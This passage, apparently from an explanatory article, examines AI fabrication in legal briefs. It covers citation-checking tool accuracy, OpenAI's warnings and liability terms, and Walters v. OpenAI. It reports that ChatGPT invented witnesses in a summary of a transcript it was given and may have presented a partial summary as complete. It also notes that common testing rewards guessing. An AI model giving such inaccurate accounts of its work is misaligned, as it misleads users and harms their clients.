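Several companies sell products that link the statements in a brief to documents in the record. The companies claim these products are accurate on trial transcripts, but no independent test appears to exist. A tool marketed to lawyers is not necessarily reliable, as CoCounsel's part in the *Farris* briefs showed.

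*MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, tested the fourth step on other kinds of text by having programs decide whether documents supported particular claims. GPT-4 and the paper's own much smaller program both scored about 75%, the average of the share of supported claims they accepted and the share of unsupported claims they rejected. Newer programs should do better, but even 75% would be useful. The table applies three accuracy rates to the illustrative brief with 200 record citations, seven of them false, and assumes that the lawyer spends three minutes on every claim the program flags.

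| Accuracy on true and false claims | False claims flagged, out of 7 | True claims flagged by mistake, out of 193 | Time to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 5 | About 48 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | About 6 | About 19 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 95% | Between 6 and 7 | About 10 | 49 minutes |

The weakest program would miss about two of the false claims but would almost certainly flag at least one, which should prompt the full ten-hour check by hand. The mistaken flags in the middle column are the danger, because people start to dismiss flags when nine out of ten are wrong, as they would be at 75%.

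The program also depends on the transcript it receives. If part of the file is missing, it will flag true testimony from the missing days, which is annoying but safe. If speech-recognition software mistakenly put the name Amarillo in the transcript, the program will find it there and may approve the claim. Correcting that error would require the recording or someone who was at the trial.

### OpenAI's warnings and its share of the responsibility

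ChatGPT shows users a short notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* for individuals that applied for most of 2025 warned that output may be inaccurate and told users not to treat it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. It also required them to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. A usage policy from October 2025 prohibits tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Aarons was licensed, so using ChatGPT to summarize a transcript for his own case would not have broken that policy.

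The terms also cap OpenAI's liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone on a $20 monthly subscription, that is $240, less than a twentieth of Aarons's fine. Business customers have separate terms, and no published report specifies which kind of account Aarons had.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment, Scarcella reports. Aarons called ChatGPT a "powerful but sometimes unstable technology" and described the case as a lesson for every professional who relies on it. No account suggests that he or anyone else has sought money from OpenAI.

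There is a reasonable case that OpenAI should bear some responsibility. It invites people to upload documents and ask for summaries, and it controls how much of a file reaches the model. Users can't see whether ChatGPT was given the whole transcript or a few passages. OpenAI's researchers have explained how common ways of testing models reward guessing. A lawyer wouldn't learn from a general notice about mistakes that ChatGPT may add people to a document he has supplied, and users who see the notice every day stop noticing it.

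But Aarons could have checked the brief more easily than any outsider, because he had the transcript. He also had a professional duty to check it and had been warned to do so. Holding OpenAI liable might also lead it to refuse all legal work, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer more than it would hurt lawyers. Nobody has shown what went wrong inside ChatGPT, so a court could not yet say that OpenAI had been careless.

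In the closest lawsuit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a real legal complaint and it falsely said the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of the company's warnings and partly because the journalist had not believed the story. The decision would not settle a claim about *Sandoval*, because Aarons did believe ChatGPT and the harm to his client was a ruined brief, not a damaged reputation.

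Such a claim would be strongest if the saved conversation showed that ChatGPT had processed only part of the transcript and presented its summary as complete. OpenAI could have prevented that by showing which pages the model had processed. The claim would be weaker if the model had the whole transcript and invented the witnesses anyway, because OpenAI warns users about that kind of error. New Mexico juries can divide responsibility for negligence by percentage, so a jury could find OpenAI negligent without excusing the lawyer.
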